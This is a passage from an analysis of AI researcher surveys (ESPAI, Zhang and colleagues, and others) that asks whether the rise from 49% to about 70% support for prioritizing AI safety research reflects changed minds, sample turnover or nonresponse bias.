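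The share answering "less" or "much less" hardly changed, which is some evidence against this explanation. If the term had lost a bad reputation, the clearest effect should have been among people who disliked what they thought it stood for, so that share should have fallen sharply. Most of the decline was instead in "about the same", an answer chosen by people with no evident objection to safety research. This fits better with researchers becoming more worried about AI, or coming to think that safety was falling behind, than with the term becoming more respectable. A change in the sample could have the same effect, since newer authors may never have thought existing efforts were sufficient.

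## Who was invited and who answered

The team's records of whom it invited help test whether support rose because the surveyed population changed. Nonresponse bias is harder to test because nobody knows how the people who didn't reply would have answered.

### From two venues to six

The four venues added in 2023 can't explain a rise that had already appeared in 2022, but they could have distorted the comparison between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. To check for this, Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, with those who had not. For 35 of 38 milestones, the dates by which the two groups gave a 50% chance of success differed by less than a year. For HLMI they differed by about three months. The largest gap was about six years, for the automation of every occupation, which respondents put 93 years away. Grace and colleagues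 concluded in their 2024 preprint that the wider pool had no notable effect on the answers they had checked.

The published comparison covers only forecasts, and groups that agree on forecasts may still disagree about what society should fund. If support among NeurIPS and ICML authors had fallen from 69% to 65% in 2023, support among authors from the other venues would have had to be 77% to bring the total to 70%. A gap that wide seems unlikely between such similar groups, especially as more than a quarter of the NeurIPS and ICML authors had also published at one of the added venues. But a smaller gap could easily hide a change of a point or two, and the change between 2022 and 2023 was no larger than that.

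### Turnover at the original two conferences

The population of authors at NeurIPS and ICML changed far more than the list of venues did. It had grown about fivefold by 2022, so even if everyone from 2016 had still been publishing there, they would have made up only about 19% of it. At least four fifths of the people eligible in 2022 were therefore probably newcomers, in the sense that they had not been on the 2016 list. (Some had worked in AI for years and simply hadn't had a paper at either conference in 2015.)

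Career lengths also suggest rapid turnover. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent in 2023 had spent five years in the area of AI they had worked in longest, so about half had entered it in 2018 or later.

How different would the newcomers have to be to produce the whole rise? Suppose that support among the 2016 population stayed at 49%, and let $n$ be the newcomers' share of the 2022 sample and $x$ the percentage of them who wanted more safety research. Then

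$$49(1-n) + xn = 69 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 49 + \frac{20}{n}$$

| Newcomers' share of the 2022 sample | Support they would have needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 99% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 60% | 82% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 71% |

If newcomers made up half the sample, 89% of them would have had to support prioritizing safety research to account for the rise. That is hard to believe, since even false information, the most widely shared worry in 2023, concerned only 86% of respondents. If newcomers made up a more realistic 80% of the sample, the required figure drops to 74%. Turnover could therefore have produced the entire rise without any researcher changing their mind, provided that newcomers were about 25 points more supportive than earlier respondents.

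The arrival of newcomers explains the rise less well if support had already reached 68% by 2019, as Zhang's survey suggests, because they had had less time to arrive. If newcomers made up 60% of that sample, 81% of them would have had to support prioritizing safety research for the explanation to hold.

In 2022, AI Impacts looked for email addresses partly in the records of its own earlier survey and of Zhang's. This must have made past participants easier to reach than other authors, which would have slightly reduced any composition effect. Re-interviews with those participants can show whether the 2016 group stayed at 49%.

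### Career length, region and employer

If newcomers were 25 points more supportive than veterans, support should vary at least slightly with career length. Grace and colleagues don't break down the safety answers by career length, region, employer or prior thought about AI risk, but they do give breakdowns for other questions about advanced AI. The most useful one shows how many respondents saw at least a 5% chance that HLMI's long-run effects would be extremely bad, for example human extinction.

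| Group, 2023 | Gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |

People who had been in their field longer were somewhat less worried. Those there since 2016 had about seven years' experience by 2023, so their figure is probably between 51% and 54%. The figure for newcomers would then be about 59% or 60%, a gap of six or seven points. If support for safety research differed by the same amount, turnover would have added about five points between 2016 and 2022, or a quarter of the rise.

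This is only a rough guide, because expecting a catastrophe is different from wanting more safety research, and the pattern almost disappears when respondents are sorted by when they started their PhDs. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority made little difference. Still, the breakdown shows no sign of a 25-point divide between generations.

Where respondents studied could also affect the results. The median respondent who had studied in Asia as an undergraduate gave a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. If the field has grown fastest in Asia, the average respondent may have become more worried for that reason alone.

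A regional shift cannot explain the whole rise, however. Of the 1,609 people who forecast HLMI in 2023 and whose region Grace and colleagues report, 39% had studied in Asia. Even if no one who had studied in Asia took the survey in 2016, and support among everyone else stayed at 49%, support in the Asia-educated group would have needed to be about 103% to bring the 2023 total to 70%.

A shift of research towards companies seems an even less likely explanation, because respondents in industry and academia gave the same median chance of extinction, 5%.

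AI Impacts thinks that researchers at frontier companies, which build the most capable AI systems, are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample. ESPAI only invites people who publish, so it misses researchers whose employers keep their work secret. If frontier companies publish less than they used to, and if their staff have unusual views on safety, this could have shifted the later results in either direction. It would have had little effect on the rise before 2022 unless the companies were already publishing much less by then.

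### What people knew when they decided to reply

Like the first invitation, the 2023 invitation revealed little about the survey. It described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The $50 payment gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to complete a survey that took a median of 16 minutes, although researchers in some countries could only choose an equivalent donation to charity.

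Recipients could still guess more from the emails, which included links to past ESPAI surveys, the names of some of the team, and affiliations such as the University of Oxford and AI Impacts. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says she sent invitations under different logos and affiliations in 2022. These included the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about advanced AI. Every combination of logos she tried got a response rate of 8% or 9% before the later reminders. Response rates varied more by affiliation, but in no sensible pattern. The rate was especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford together with its own Future of Humanity Institute.

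Grace warns that this was not a careful experiment, because she was trying to raise the response rate and also changed other parts of the email. It also measured only how many people replied. If the logo attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptics, the results would be skewed even though the response rate stayed the same.

Some people did see questions before deciding whether to answer. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them left without answering anything. They could have seen up to three pages, the third of which mentioned human extinction. If none of those 492 wanted more safety research, support among everyone who opened the survey would be 59% instead of 70%. That is a worst case, since many of them presumably left for reasons unrelated to their views, such as lack of time.

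People who leave a survey partway through can cause the same problem. Grace argues that this can hardly have affected the results, because 95% of the 2023 respondents reached the end. But Grace and colleagues report that only 73% finished in 2022, and the safety question came late in the survey. If everyone who left early that year would have answered "about the same" or lower, support would have been about 50%, and the rise since 2016 would almost vanish. The 2023 result makes this very unlikely. Few people left early in 2023, so the same worst-case calculation lowers support that year only from 70% to 67%. If early departures had inflated the 2022 figure by 19 points, support should have dropped sharply in 2023.

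### How much nonrespondents could matter

Far more people never replied at all. If a fraction $r$ of those invited replied, a share $s$ of them wanted more safety research, and a share $x$ of the nonrespondents did too, then the true share among everyone invited is

$$S = rs + (1-r)x$$

In 2022, about 17% of the researchers invited responded, and 69% of respondents wanted more safety research. Support among everyone invited could therefore have been anywhere from 12%, if no nonrespondents wanted more, to 95%, if all of them did. It would have equalled the 2016 figure of 49% if about 45% of nonrespondents wanted more.

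These limits are wide because they are calculated without assuming anything about the nonrespondents, and any survey with a similar response rate has limits about as wide. Grace and colleagues defend their rates as normal for a large survey of experts. They cite Hamilton (2003), which found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This comparison shows that ESPAI's response rates are no worse than those of comparable surveys, but it doesn't show that its respondents are typical of the field.

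It helps to ask how much more often supporters would have had to reply.

| Supporters' response rate relative to everyone else's | True support in 2022 |
|---|---|
| the same | 69% |
| 1.2 times | 65% |
| 1.5 times | 60% |
| 2 times | 53% |
| 2.3 times | 49% |

True support could have been 49% only if about 24% of supporters replied and 10% of everyone else did. That is a big difference for an email that didn't mention safety. It is much more plausible that supporters were 1.2 times as likely to reply as everyone else, which would make the 2022 figure about four points too high.

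### Why the bias would have to grow

Even a large response bias doesn't create a trend if it stays the same. If supporters had been 1.5 times as likely as others to reply in both 2016 and 2022, true support would have risen from 39% to 60%, or 21 points instead of the measured 20.

The falling response rate isn't enough to change this. If respondents were always 20 points more supportive than nonrespondents, the surveys would have overstated support by about 16 points in 2016, 17 in 2022 and 18 in 2024, because nonrespondents were a larger share of the population each time.

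Changes in response rate also don't match the changes in support over time. Grace and colleagues report that Zhang's team sent its 2019 survey to 2,652 people, which gives a response rate of 20%. That is about the same as ESPAI's in 2016, but support was 19 points higher. Between 2023 and 2024, ESPAI's response rate fell by a third and support rose by only two points.

Nonresponse could explain the rise only if the kind of person who replied had changed a great deal. If supporters and others were equally likely to reply in 2016, the response rate among supporters would have had to rise from 21% to 24% by 2022 while everyone else's fell from 21% to 10%. This is conceivable because the first survey became famous. According to Grace, its paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, and from 2022 the invitations linked to earlier waves. Researchers who worry about AI may have become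 more likely to reply, and those who thought the first wave had contributed to a scare may have become less likely to.

The wider pool in 2023 partly tests for bias from familiarity with the survey. Most authors from the added venues had probably never received an ESPAI invitation before, so any such bias should have weakened. AI Impacts makes this argument about the extinction questions, whose answers stayed much the same. Support for safety research didn't fall either. But people can know of a survey without having received it, and by 2023 ESPAI had been in the news for years.

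### The charge that worried people answer more

Critics have argued that ESPAI's figures on AI risk are too high because people who are worried about AI are more eager to take the survey. In the *FAQ*, Grace answers "Probably not" to the question of whether this inflates the figures much. She thinks researchers who work on existential risk from AI are probably more likely to take part, and a handful have written to make sure that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. But she argues that such researchers are too few to make much difference.

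This holds up well for the safety question. If all of the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest in smarter-than-human machines wanted more safety research, and the team had removed them from the 2023 sample, support would have fallen from 70% to 67%. (Only 7.6% had thought as much about when HLMI would arrive.)

Sceptics who refuse to take part would push the results in the same direction. In 2024 Grace gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI and attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. She says this might suggest that about 10% of nonrespondents stay away because of their opinions, though she doubts the number is that high. If it were 10% in 2022, and none of those people wanted more safety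 research, true support would have been about 63%.

Grace's strongest reply is that people who had barely thought about the subject, and so had little reason to seek out the survey, gave the same median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar as the whole sample, 5%. This is a good defence of the extinction figure, but not necessarily of the answers to the safety question. Respondents like round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% while many of the answers around it change. In the same wave, people who had given the issue "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought had a median of 9%.

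Grace and colleagues also report a much larger difference between these groups. In one table, 71% of people who had thought a lot gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome of HLMI, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The 71% looks like a mistake, because another table in the same appendix gives that group's median as 5%. If 71% of the group had answered above 10%, the median would also be above 10%.

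Without a breakdown of the safety answers by prior thought, it's impossible to say how far below 70% support was among respondents who had thought less. In 2023, 1,113 respondents, about 41% of the total, had thought "a lot" or "a great deal". If all of them wanted more safety research, support among the others would be only 49%, but such unanimity is very unlikely.

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, funded the 2023 survey. In response to suspicions about this funding, Grace says that money for such work has been easy to find, so the team had little incentive to please anyone. She adds that much of the funding went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias in who answered.

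### Which groups were missing

The team also checked directly whether some groups were underrepresented among respondents. For the 2023 wave, it took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents and used public information to guess each person's gender, region, employer, citation count and PhD start year.

| Group | How often they responded | Their answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|
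| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | same median chance of extinction as academics |
| Women | 66% as common | expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% of the average rate | about as likely as others to see a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome |
| People in Asia | 84% of the average rate | expected HLMI earlier and gave extinction a higher chance |

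The 2024 preprint gives the figures for industry and women relative to everyone invited, which would make the imbalances slightly larger. AI Impacts points out that the shortage of respondents from Asia is evidence against the critics' charge, since respondents from Asia were more worried than average and a representative sample would have included more of them.

The effect of under-representation on the safety figure depends on how under-represented a group is and how much its views differ from everyone else's. People educated in Asia made up about 39% of respondents but perhaps 46% of those invited. If their support differed from everyone else's by 20 points, the error would be about 1.5 points. Only around one in ten were women, so the same difference would produce an error of less than a point. The paper doesn't give the share of invited authors who worked in industry, but if it was 30%,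 a 20-point difference would shift the result by a little over two points. Even if all three errors ran in the same direction, they would total less than five points, and they would affect the trend only if they had arisen since 2016.

Anonymized responses for the 2022 and 2023 waves are public. If the files list each person's characteristics next to their answers, an analyst could reweight the safety answers to count people from under-represented groups for more. Grace and colleagues don't report a reweighted figure for the safety question. Reweighting by characteristics that the team looked up only for its sample of 369 respondents would give a noisy result, because only about half of them would have received the question.

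Reweighting also can't correct for differences in opinion between people who reply and people who don't. If worried women and worried men both reply more often than their calmer colleagues, adjusting for the share of women won't remove that bias. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 as a better test. Researchers who reply only for a large payment are probably more like the ones who never reply. If they wanted more safety research as often as the other respondents did, there would be much less reason to worry about the missing answers.

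## Evidence on whether researchers changed their minds

The best evidence would come from researchers who answered the safety question twice. Zhang's team resurveyed earlier respondents in 2019 and AI Impacts did so in 2022, but no comparison of the same people's safety answers is known from either survey. The evidence on whether individuals changed their minds is therefore indirect and comes mainly from their other answers in the same surveys.

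### The people who answered twice

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), the companion to the 2019 team's paper on governance, reports that the team wrote to all 352 people who had responded in 2016. Of these, 84 (24%) replied, and the team could match 49 of them to usable forecasts from about three years earlier.

The year by which these 49 people gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, this shift could easily be random. Most of the team's tests found no significant change, though one found a significant delay among those who had estimated the probability of HLMI by fixed dates (p = 0.03). Still, if researchers had grown more worried because AI was arriving faster than they expected, their forecasts should have moved earlier.

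It is unclear whether the team also repeated the 2016 safety question. In a comment on *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), a member of Zhang's team wrote that returning respondents were asked exactly the question they had answered in 2016. They gave HLMI and the milestones as examples but did not mention safety. The main text of *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports only the overall figure of 68%, which is for a newly worded question.

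The two papers also differ on whether that figure includes the returning respondents. The governance paper counts 524 respondents out of 3,030 people contacted, including the 2016 participants, while the forecasting paper counts 524 out of 2,652 new contacts and lists the 84 separately. If the 84 were among the 524 and their support had stayed at 49%, the other 440 would have needed about 72% support to bring the total to 68%, which is quite plausible. The total therefore doesn't show whether the returning respondents changed their minds.

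Even a full comparison would have covered only about 40 of the 84 people in the panel, because only 167 of the 352 respondents in 2016 answered the safety question. A 20-point rise among 40 people is a net gain of eight supporters. Some people would switch in each direction, and if opinion had not changed overall, each switch would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as lopsided as ten switches toward support and two away from it would then happen by chance about 4% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as twelve toward and four away about 8%. The panel could therefore only just have detected a change as big as the one in the main surveys.

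Outsiders can't make the comparison because Zhang's team promised respondents privacy and did not release the individual answers in full. The 2022 panel may have been larger, since it covered participants in both earlier surveys, but AI Impacts gives no panel results on its page for that year.

The 2019 panel offers a little evidence about turnover. Zhang and colleagues asked returning and new respondents how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity in the long run, and the two groups' average answers did not differ significantly. If newer authors had very different attitudes to advanced AI, a gap might have appeared. The test is weak, though, because the returning group was small and the two groups read different definitions of HLMI.

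### Timelines moved at the wrong time

An obvious explanation for the rise in support is that researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner. The dates don't fit.

| | ESPAI 2016 | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | ESPAI 2022 | ESPAI 2023 | ESPAI 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% | – |
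| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, mean | 9% | 7% | 14% | 9% | – |
| Chance of an extremely good outcome, median | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% | – |
| Chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, median | not asked | – | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Support share | 49% | 68% | 69% | 70% | 72% |

(The 2019 date uses a different definition of HLMI and a different way of combining forecasts. Applied to the 2016 answers, that method gives 2058 instead of 2061.)

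Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved by one year, and support for prioritizing AI safety research rose by 20 percentage points. In the next survey wave, the date moved 13 years earlier and support rose by one point. In the 2024 wave, the date reportedly moved another five years earlier and support rose by two points.

The shorter wait for HLMI probably doesn't explain on its own why support rose by 20 points between 2016 and 2022. The forecast wait fell by eight years over that period, from 45 to about 37, mostly because time had passed. By the end of 2024 it had fallen by another 19 years, to about 18, but support had risen by only three more points.

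Other responses from 2022 don't suggest that researchers had become convinced AI was speeding up either. Grace and colleagues report that the predicted date for the automation of every occupation moved from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in the 2022 survey. The share of respondents who thought their own area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it fell from 67% to 56%. AI Impacts also asked about an argument that AI doing its own research would make technological progress ten times faster within a few years. In 2022, 54% gave it at least an even chance of being broadly right, compared with 51% in 2016.

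The 2019 survey offers better support for the timelines explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that the predicted dates for 13 of 18 milestones had moved earlier since 2016, including by almost 25 years for an AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller. The shift is more impressive because respondents in 2019 predicted when someone would achieve each milestone and make it public, while those in 2016 predicted only when a leading lab could achieve it. Since support had apparently reached 68% by then, researchers may have been reacting to progress on particular tasks rather than to a change in when they expected HLMI.

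However, whether the milestone dates had changed significantly depended on the statistical test. The returning respondents' milestone forecasts hadn't moved earlier, and by one test they had moved later (p = 0.041). Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety expected HLMI slightly later, if anything, but the difference wasn't significant.

These comparisons use averages, which can move together or apart for many reasons. A closer test would check whether, within one wave, the respondents who expected HLMI soonest were also the most likely to want more safety research. If they weren't, it would be hard to argue that shorter timelines drove the trend. Even if they were, that explanation would still have a timing problem, because expected dates hardly moved while support was rising most.

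### Fear of catastrophe doesn't track support either

Researchers were somewhat more pessimistic about HLMI's long-run effects in 2022 than in 2016, which could account for part of the rise in support for prioritizing safety research. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome in both years, but in AI Impacts' averages that chance rose from 9% to 14%, and the combined chance of all bad outcomes rose from 23% to 31%. The median chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, though the average fell only from 27% to 24%.

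In the other waves, however, support for safety research did not rise and fall with pessimism. In 2019 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome an average chance of only 7%, less than in 2016, yet 68% of them wanted more safety research. In 2023 the average returned to 9% and the share of respondents who saw at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, but support did not fall. The average estimate in 2023 was therefore about the same as in 2016, while support for safety research was 21 points higher.

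The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment then doubled, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. A small change in answers can produce this doubling. Most people give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as slightly more than half of them answer 10% or higher. In 2023, 47% of respondents to the broadest version of the question already did. If the 2024 figure is for the same version, an increase of about four percentage points in that share would have been enough to double the median.

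Differences in who answered may also explain an odd result from 2022. The median chance of extinction from a failure to control AI was 10%, while the median for extinction from AI in general was 5%, although a general category can't be less likely than one of its parts. Grace (2022) suggests that this happened because different people answered the two questions and the median lay close to the boundary between answers of 5% and answers of 10%.

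The questions about Russell's alignment argument give better evidence of a change in attitude. According to Grace and colleagues, respondents in the later waves rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder to solve than respondents did in 2016.

The importance rating isn't relative to the present level, so a belief that safety work had fallen behind the rest of AI would not by itself raise it. Its rise therefore suggests that at least some of the extra support came from greater concern. The rise doesn't show whether existing researchers became more concerned or new researchers were more concerned to begin with.

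### What may have persuaded them

If timelines weren't the main cause, several others are possible. One possibility, which applies only to the years after 2022, is that nearly everyone open to persuasion had already been persuaded, so support barely moved when timelines shortened. The remaining 30% or so may have objections that don't depend on how soon HLMI arrives. For example, someone who thinks ordinary engineering already makes AI safe enough may think so whether HLMI is 40 years away or 15.

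Growth in safety research could have had a similar effect, because respondents were asked to compare against the present level. Under either explanation, shorter timelines could have mattered after 2022, but neither can make them the cause of the rise in support before then.

Wider acceptance of safety as a research topic fits the earlier period better. In 2019, only 3% of respondents to Zhang's survey said they were "not familiar at all" with AI safety, and 15% said they were "very familiar" (the questionnaire's example was having worked on the topic). AI safety was clearly not obscure by then, but there are no matching figures for 2016 to show whether familiarity had grown.

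After consulting AI researchers who worked on safety, Zhang's team also replaced the 2016 definition of AI safety research with one about making AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend. The new definition did not mention existential risk or policy. Its examples were interpretable algorithms, systems that cope with unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs, and behaviour that matches the operator's true intentions. Most machine learning researchers would recognise all of this as normal technical work.

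Such an agreeable description may have attracted some of the 68%, but AI Impacts got 69% in 2022 with the old definition, which included existential risk. The higher support therefore did not depend on a more agreeable description, at least by 2022.

In 2022, 59% of the respondents asked about other people's concerns over future AI risks attributed them largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, slightly more than in 2023. This is compatible with support for safety research, since a researcher can think the public is confused about AI and still want more work on making it reliable.

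Failures of deployed systems and harm already being done could also have raised support. Zhang's team asked researchers how important it was for companies and governments to manage various problems over the next ten years. The five rated most important were bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars, critical system failures, data privacy and mass surveillance. A researcher could worry about any of these without expecting HLMI.

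Concern about present problems also fits with researchers' low 2019 estimates of the chance of catastrophe. If support really had risen to 68% by then while fear of an extremely bad outcome had not, nearer and more ordinary risks are the more likely cause. But the evidence is weak, because neither team asked the same question about present problems in both 2016 and 2019.

### Events between the waves

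A list of dated events can rule out some explanations, since nothing that happened after a wave can have influenced its answers.

| Period | Change in support | Some events in that period |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2016 to autumn 2019 | +19 points, with a different definition | Early technical safety papers; Google employees' protest over military AI (2018); OpenAI's staged release of the text generator GPT-2 (2019) |
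| Autumn 2019 to mid-2022 | +1 | GPT-3; NeurIPS begins requiring impact statements with papers (both 2020) |
| Mid-2022 to October 2023 | +1 | ChatGPT (November 2022); GPT-4 and two open letters on AI risk (2023) |
| October 2023 to December 2024 | +2 | White House order on AI (30 October 2023); an AI system reaches silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July 2024) |

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, came out in June 2016, as the first wave was ending. It presented safety as a set of practical research problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase even if no one has told it not to. Such work grew in the following years, and it could have persuaded researchers who had thought of safety as philosophy. The 2019 definition is much like that research programme.

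The timing is consistent with safety papers having changed researchers' minds, but many other things also grew after 2016, including AI conferences, computing budgets and newspaper coverage of biased algorithms. With only one 20-point rise to explain, we can't tell from dates alone which of them mattered. The change in opinion could also have led to the papers, if researchers became interested in safety for some other reason and then wrote more about it.

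Events may also take years to affect opinion, or may move researchers in opposite directions. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The letter and the statement might have worried some researchers and annoyed others, with little effect on average opinion.

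Still, most of the rise came before ChatGPT and the publicity around it, which is evidence against them as the main cause. The White House order can't have affected answers to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey because it came six days after the survey closed, though they cite it among the developments around that survey.

A better way to identify the cause would be to ask researchers who want more safety research what convinced them and whether they ever thought otherwise. Memories of past opinions are unreliable, but the answers would at least distinguish researchers who remember changing their minds from those who say they always held this view.

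### Views on the pace of AI

The answers on pace don't show that the rise in support for safety research was a rise in support for slowing AI down. In the 2024 wave, 34% of respondents said that faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose slower progress.

Since 72% wanted more safety research, at least 38% of researchers must have wanted more of it without preferring slower progress, even if everyone who preferred slower progress was also a supporter. That is more than half of all supporters. By the same reasoning, at least 6% wanted both faster progress and more safety research. (Different random subsets may have answered the two questions, so these limits are estimates for the surveyed population.)

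The split had hardly changed since 2023, when Grace and colleagues found that few people wanted a drastic slowdown. Only 5% chose "much slower", compared with 16% who chose "much faster".

A researcher might reasonably want more safety research without a slowdown in AI progress. She might think that safety researchers need access to stronger systems to find out how they fail, or that AI will save many lives in medicine and better safety work would let people use it sooner. Another researcher might want a slowdown because safety research takes time. Both would choose "more" on the safety question despite disagreeing about how fast AI should advance.

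## What other surveys of AI researchers found

Surveys by other teams can show whether strong support for safety work depends on whom ESPAI invites or how it words the question. Critics have questioned both. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complains that ESPAI leaves out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspects that people keen to be heard are more likely to reply.

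Three teams have asked fairly broad groups of researchers related questions. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a small group, mostly NeurIPS authors. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the three surveys, in which a University College London (UCL) team asked AI authors in general about their hopes and fears. It also describes a poll of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society.

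| Survey | Who answered | Number | Response | Closest question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, May–June 2022 | people with at least two recent papers at the main NLP venues | 327 | about 5% of all such authors | understanding artificial general intelligence, with its benefits and risks, "should be a significant priority for NLP researchers" | 58% agreed |
| Field, published 2025 | mostly NeurIPS authors, with some PhD students and safety researchers | 111 | about 10% | "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agreed |
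| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020 | 4,260 | 7.6% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
| AAAI poll | AAAI members | 475 | – | an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, or the direct pursuit of artificial general intelligence | 77% put the balance first |

### Support for safety work in other samples

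The NLP survey ran at almost the same time as ESPAI's 2022 wave, in which 69% wanted more safety research. A smaller share, 58%, agreed with the NLP survey's statement, but that statement was harder to agree with. Respondents had to consider the topic a "significant priority" for NLP researchers, while ESPAI's respondents only had to want society to prioritize safety research more. The statement also covered only artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, which excludes much of what ESPAI counts as safety research. However, it mentioned benefits as well as risks, so someone enthusiastic about AGI and unworried by it could also have agreed.

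More of these researchers called AGI a priority than feared a disaster. Only 36% found it plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Even if all of them wanted AGI to be a priority, roughly another 22% wanted that without finding such a catastrophe plausible. (Some respondents complained that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison, so 36% may understate how many had serious worries.)

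Michael and colleagues' sample is not very representative. They advertised the survey through mailing lists, Twitter and a conference instead of inviting a fixed list of people, so they could not calculate a response rate. Of the respondents, 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main association, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter.

Another item in the same survey, like ESPAI's question, was about giving something more priority than it has now. A large majority agreed that NLP researchers should give more priority to insights from fields such as cognitive science and sociolinguistics. People can agree with that without fearing anything or giving anything up, and some of the 70% support in ESPAI was probably just as easy to give.

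Field's survey is more closely related to safety work, but someone could agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and still think they are concerned enough already. Responses to another of Field's statements are more useful, because only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Some people agree with almost any statement they are shown, which tends to inflate support in surveys of this type. Here, this tendency would have inflated the share critical of safety work, so it can't explain why that share was so low.

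This sample also shows that researchers can support safety work without much fear of AI. Field found that 43% of respondents thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. At least 20% must therefore have believed both that these risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

The survey was part of a fellowship on AI safety in Cambridge, and Field recruited some respondents from the fellows. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers. Even if all of them agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, about 75% of the other respondents did too. The margin of error is about eight points either way, and the calculation doesn't correct for people who ignored the email because the topic bored or annoyed them.

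Field also asked how well respondents knew some ideas from safety research. A third had never heard of the AI alignment problem or knew only the name, and 58% said the same of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. If ESPAI's respondents know safety research as poorly, many of them are guessing how much of it is done now when they say whether it should have more priority.

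An experiment in the same survey is relevant to the worry that ESPAI's earlier questions about advanced AI push people towards wanting more safety research. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk, then repeated questions from the survey. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

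Respondents to the AAAI poll had to choose between two goals, unlike those answering ESPAI's question. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. This suggests support for caution even when it means giving something up, although many may have felt they were giving up little, since 76% also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The poll is also about how to design AI systems, and someone who wants safe products may see no need for more safety research.

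Together, these results make it unlikely that ESPAI's majority comes only from its choice of venues or its wording. They don't show that another team would get a figure near 70% if it asked its own sample ESPAI's exact question. They also can't confirm the rise since 2016, because each measures opinion at only one point in time.

### How 3% and 70% can both be true

The UCL survey seems at first to contradict ESPAI. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors, chosen at random from a list of 165,226, and offered no payment. Their response rate was 7.6% counting everyone who started the survey, but only 5.3% of those invited finished it. Of the 4,260 people in the final data, 3,718 wrote an answer when asked what worried them most about AI.

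The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The table lists the four most common worries and some others related to safety research.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Models that no one can explain | 3.8% |
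| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Existential risk was the main worry of about 126 people, though the exact number depends on how the team sorted the answers. It put "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under general safety, and it had a separate category for human disempowerment, which ESPAI groups with extinction. The categories that might cover AI getting out of control (existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, general safety and disempowerment) were together the main worry of at most 12% of researchers.

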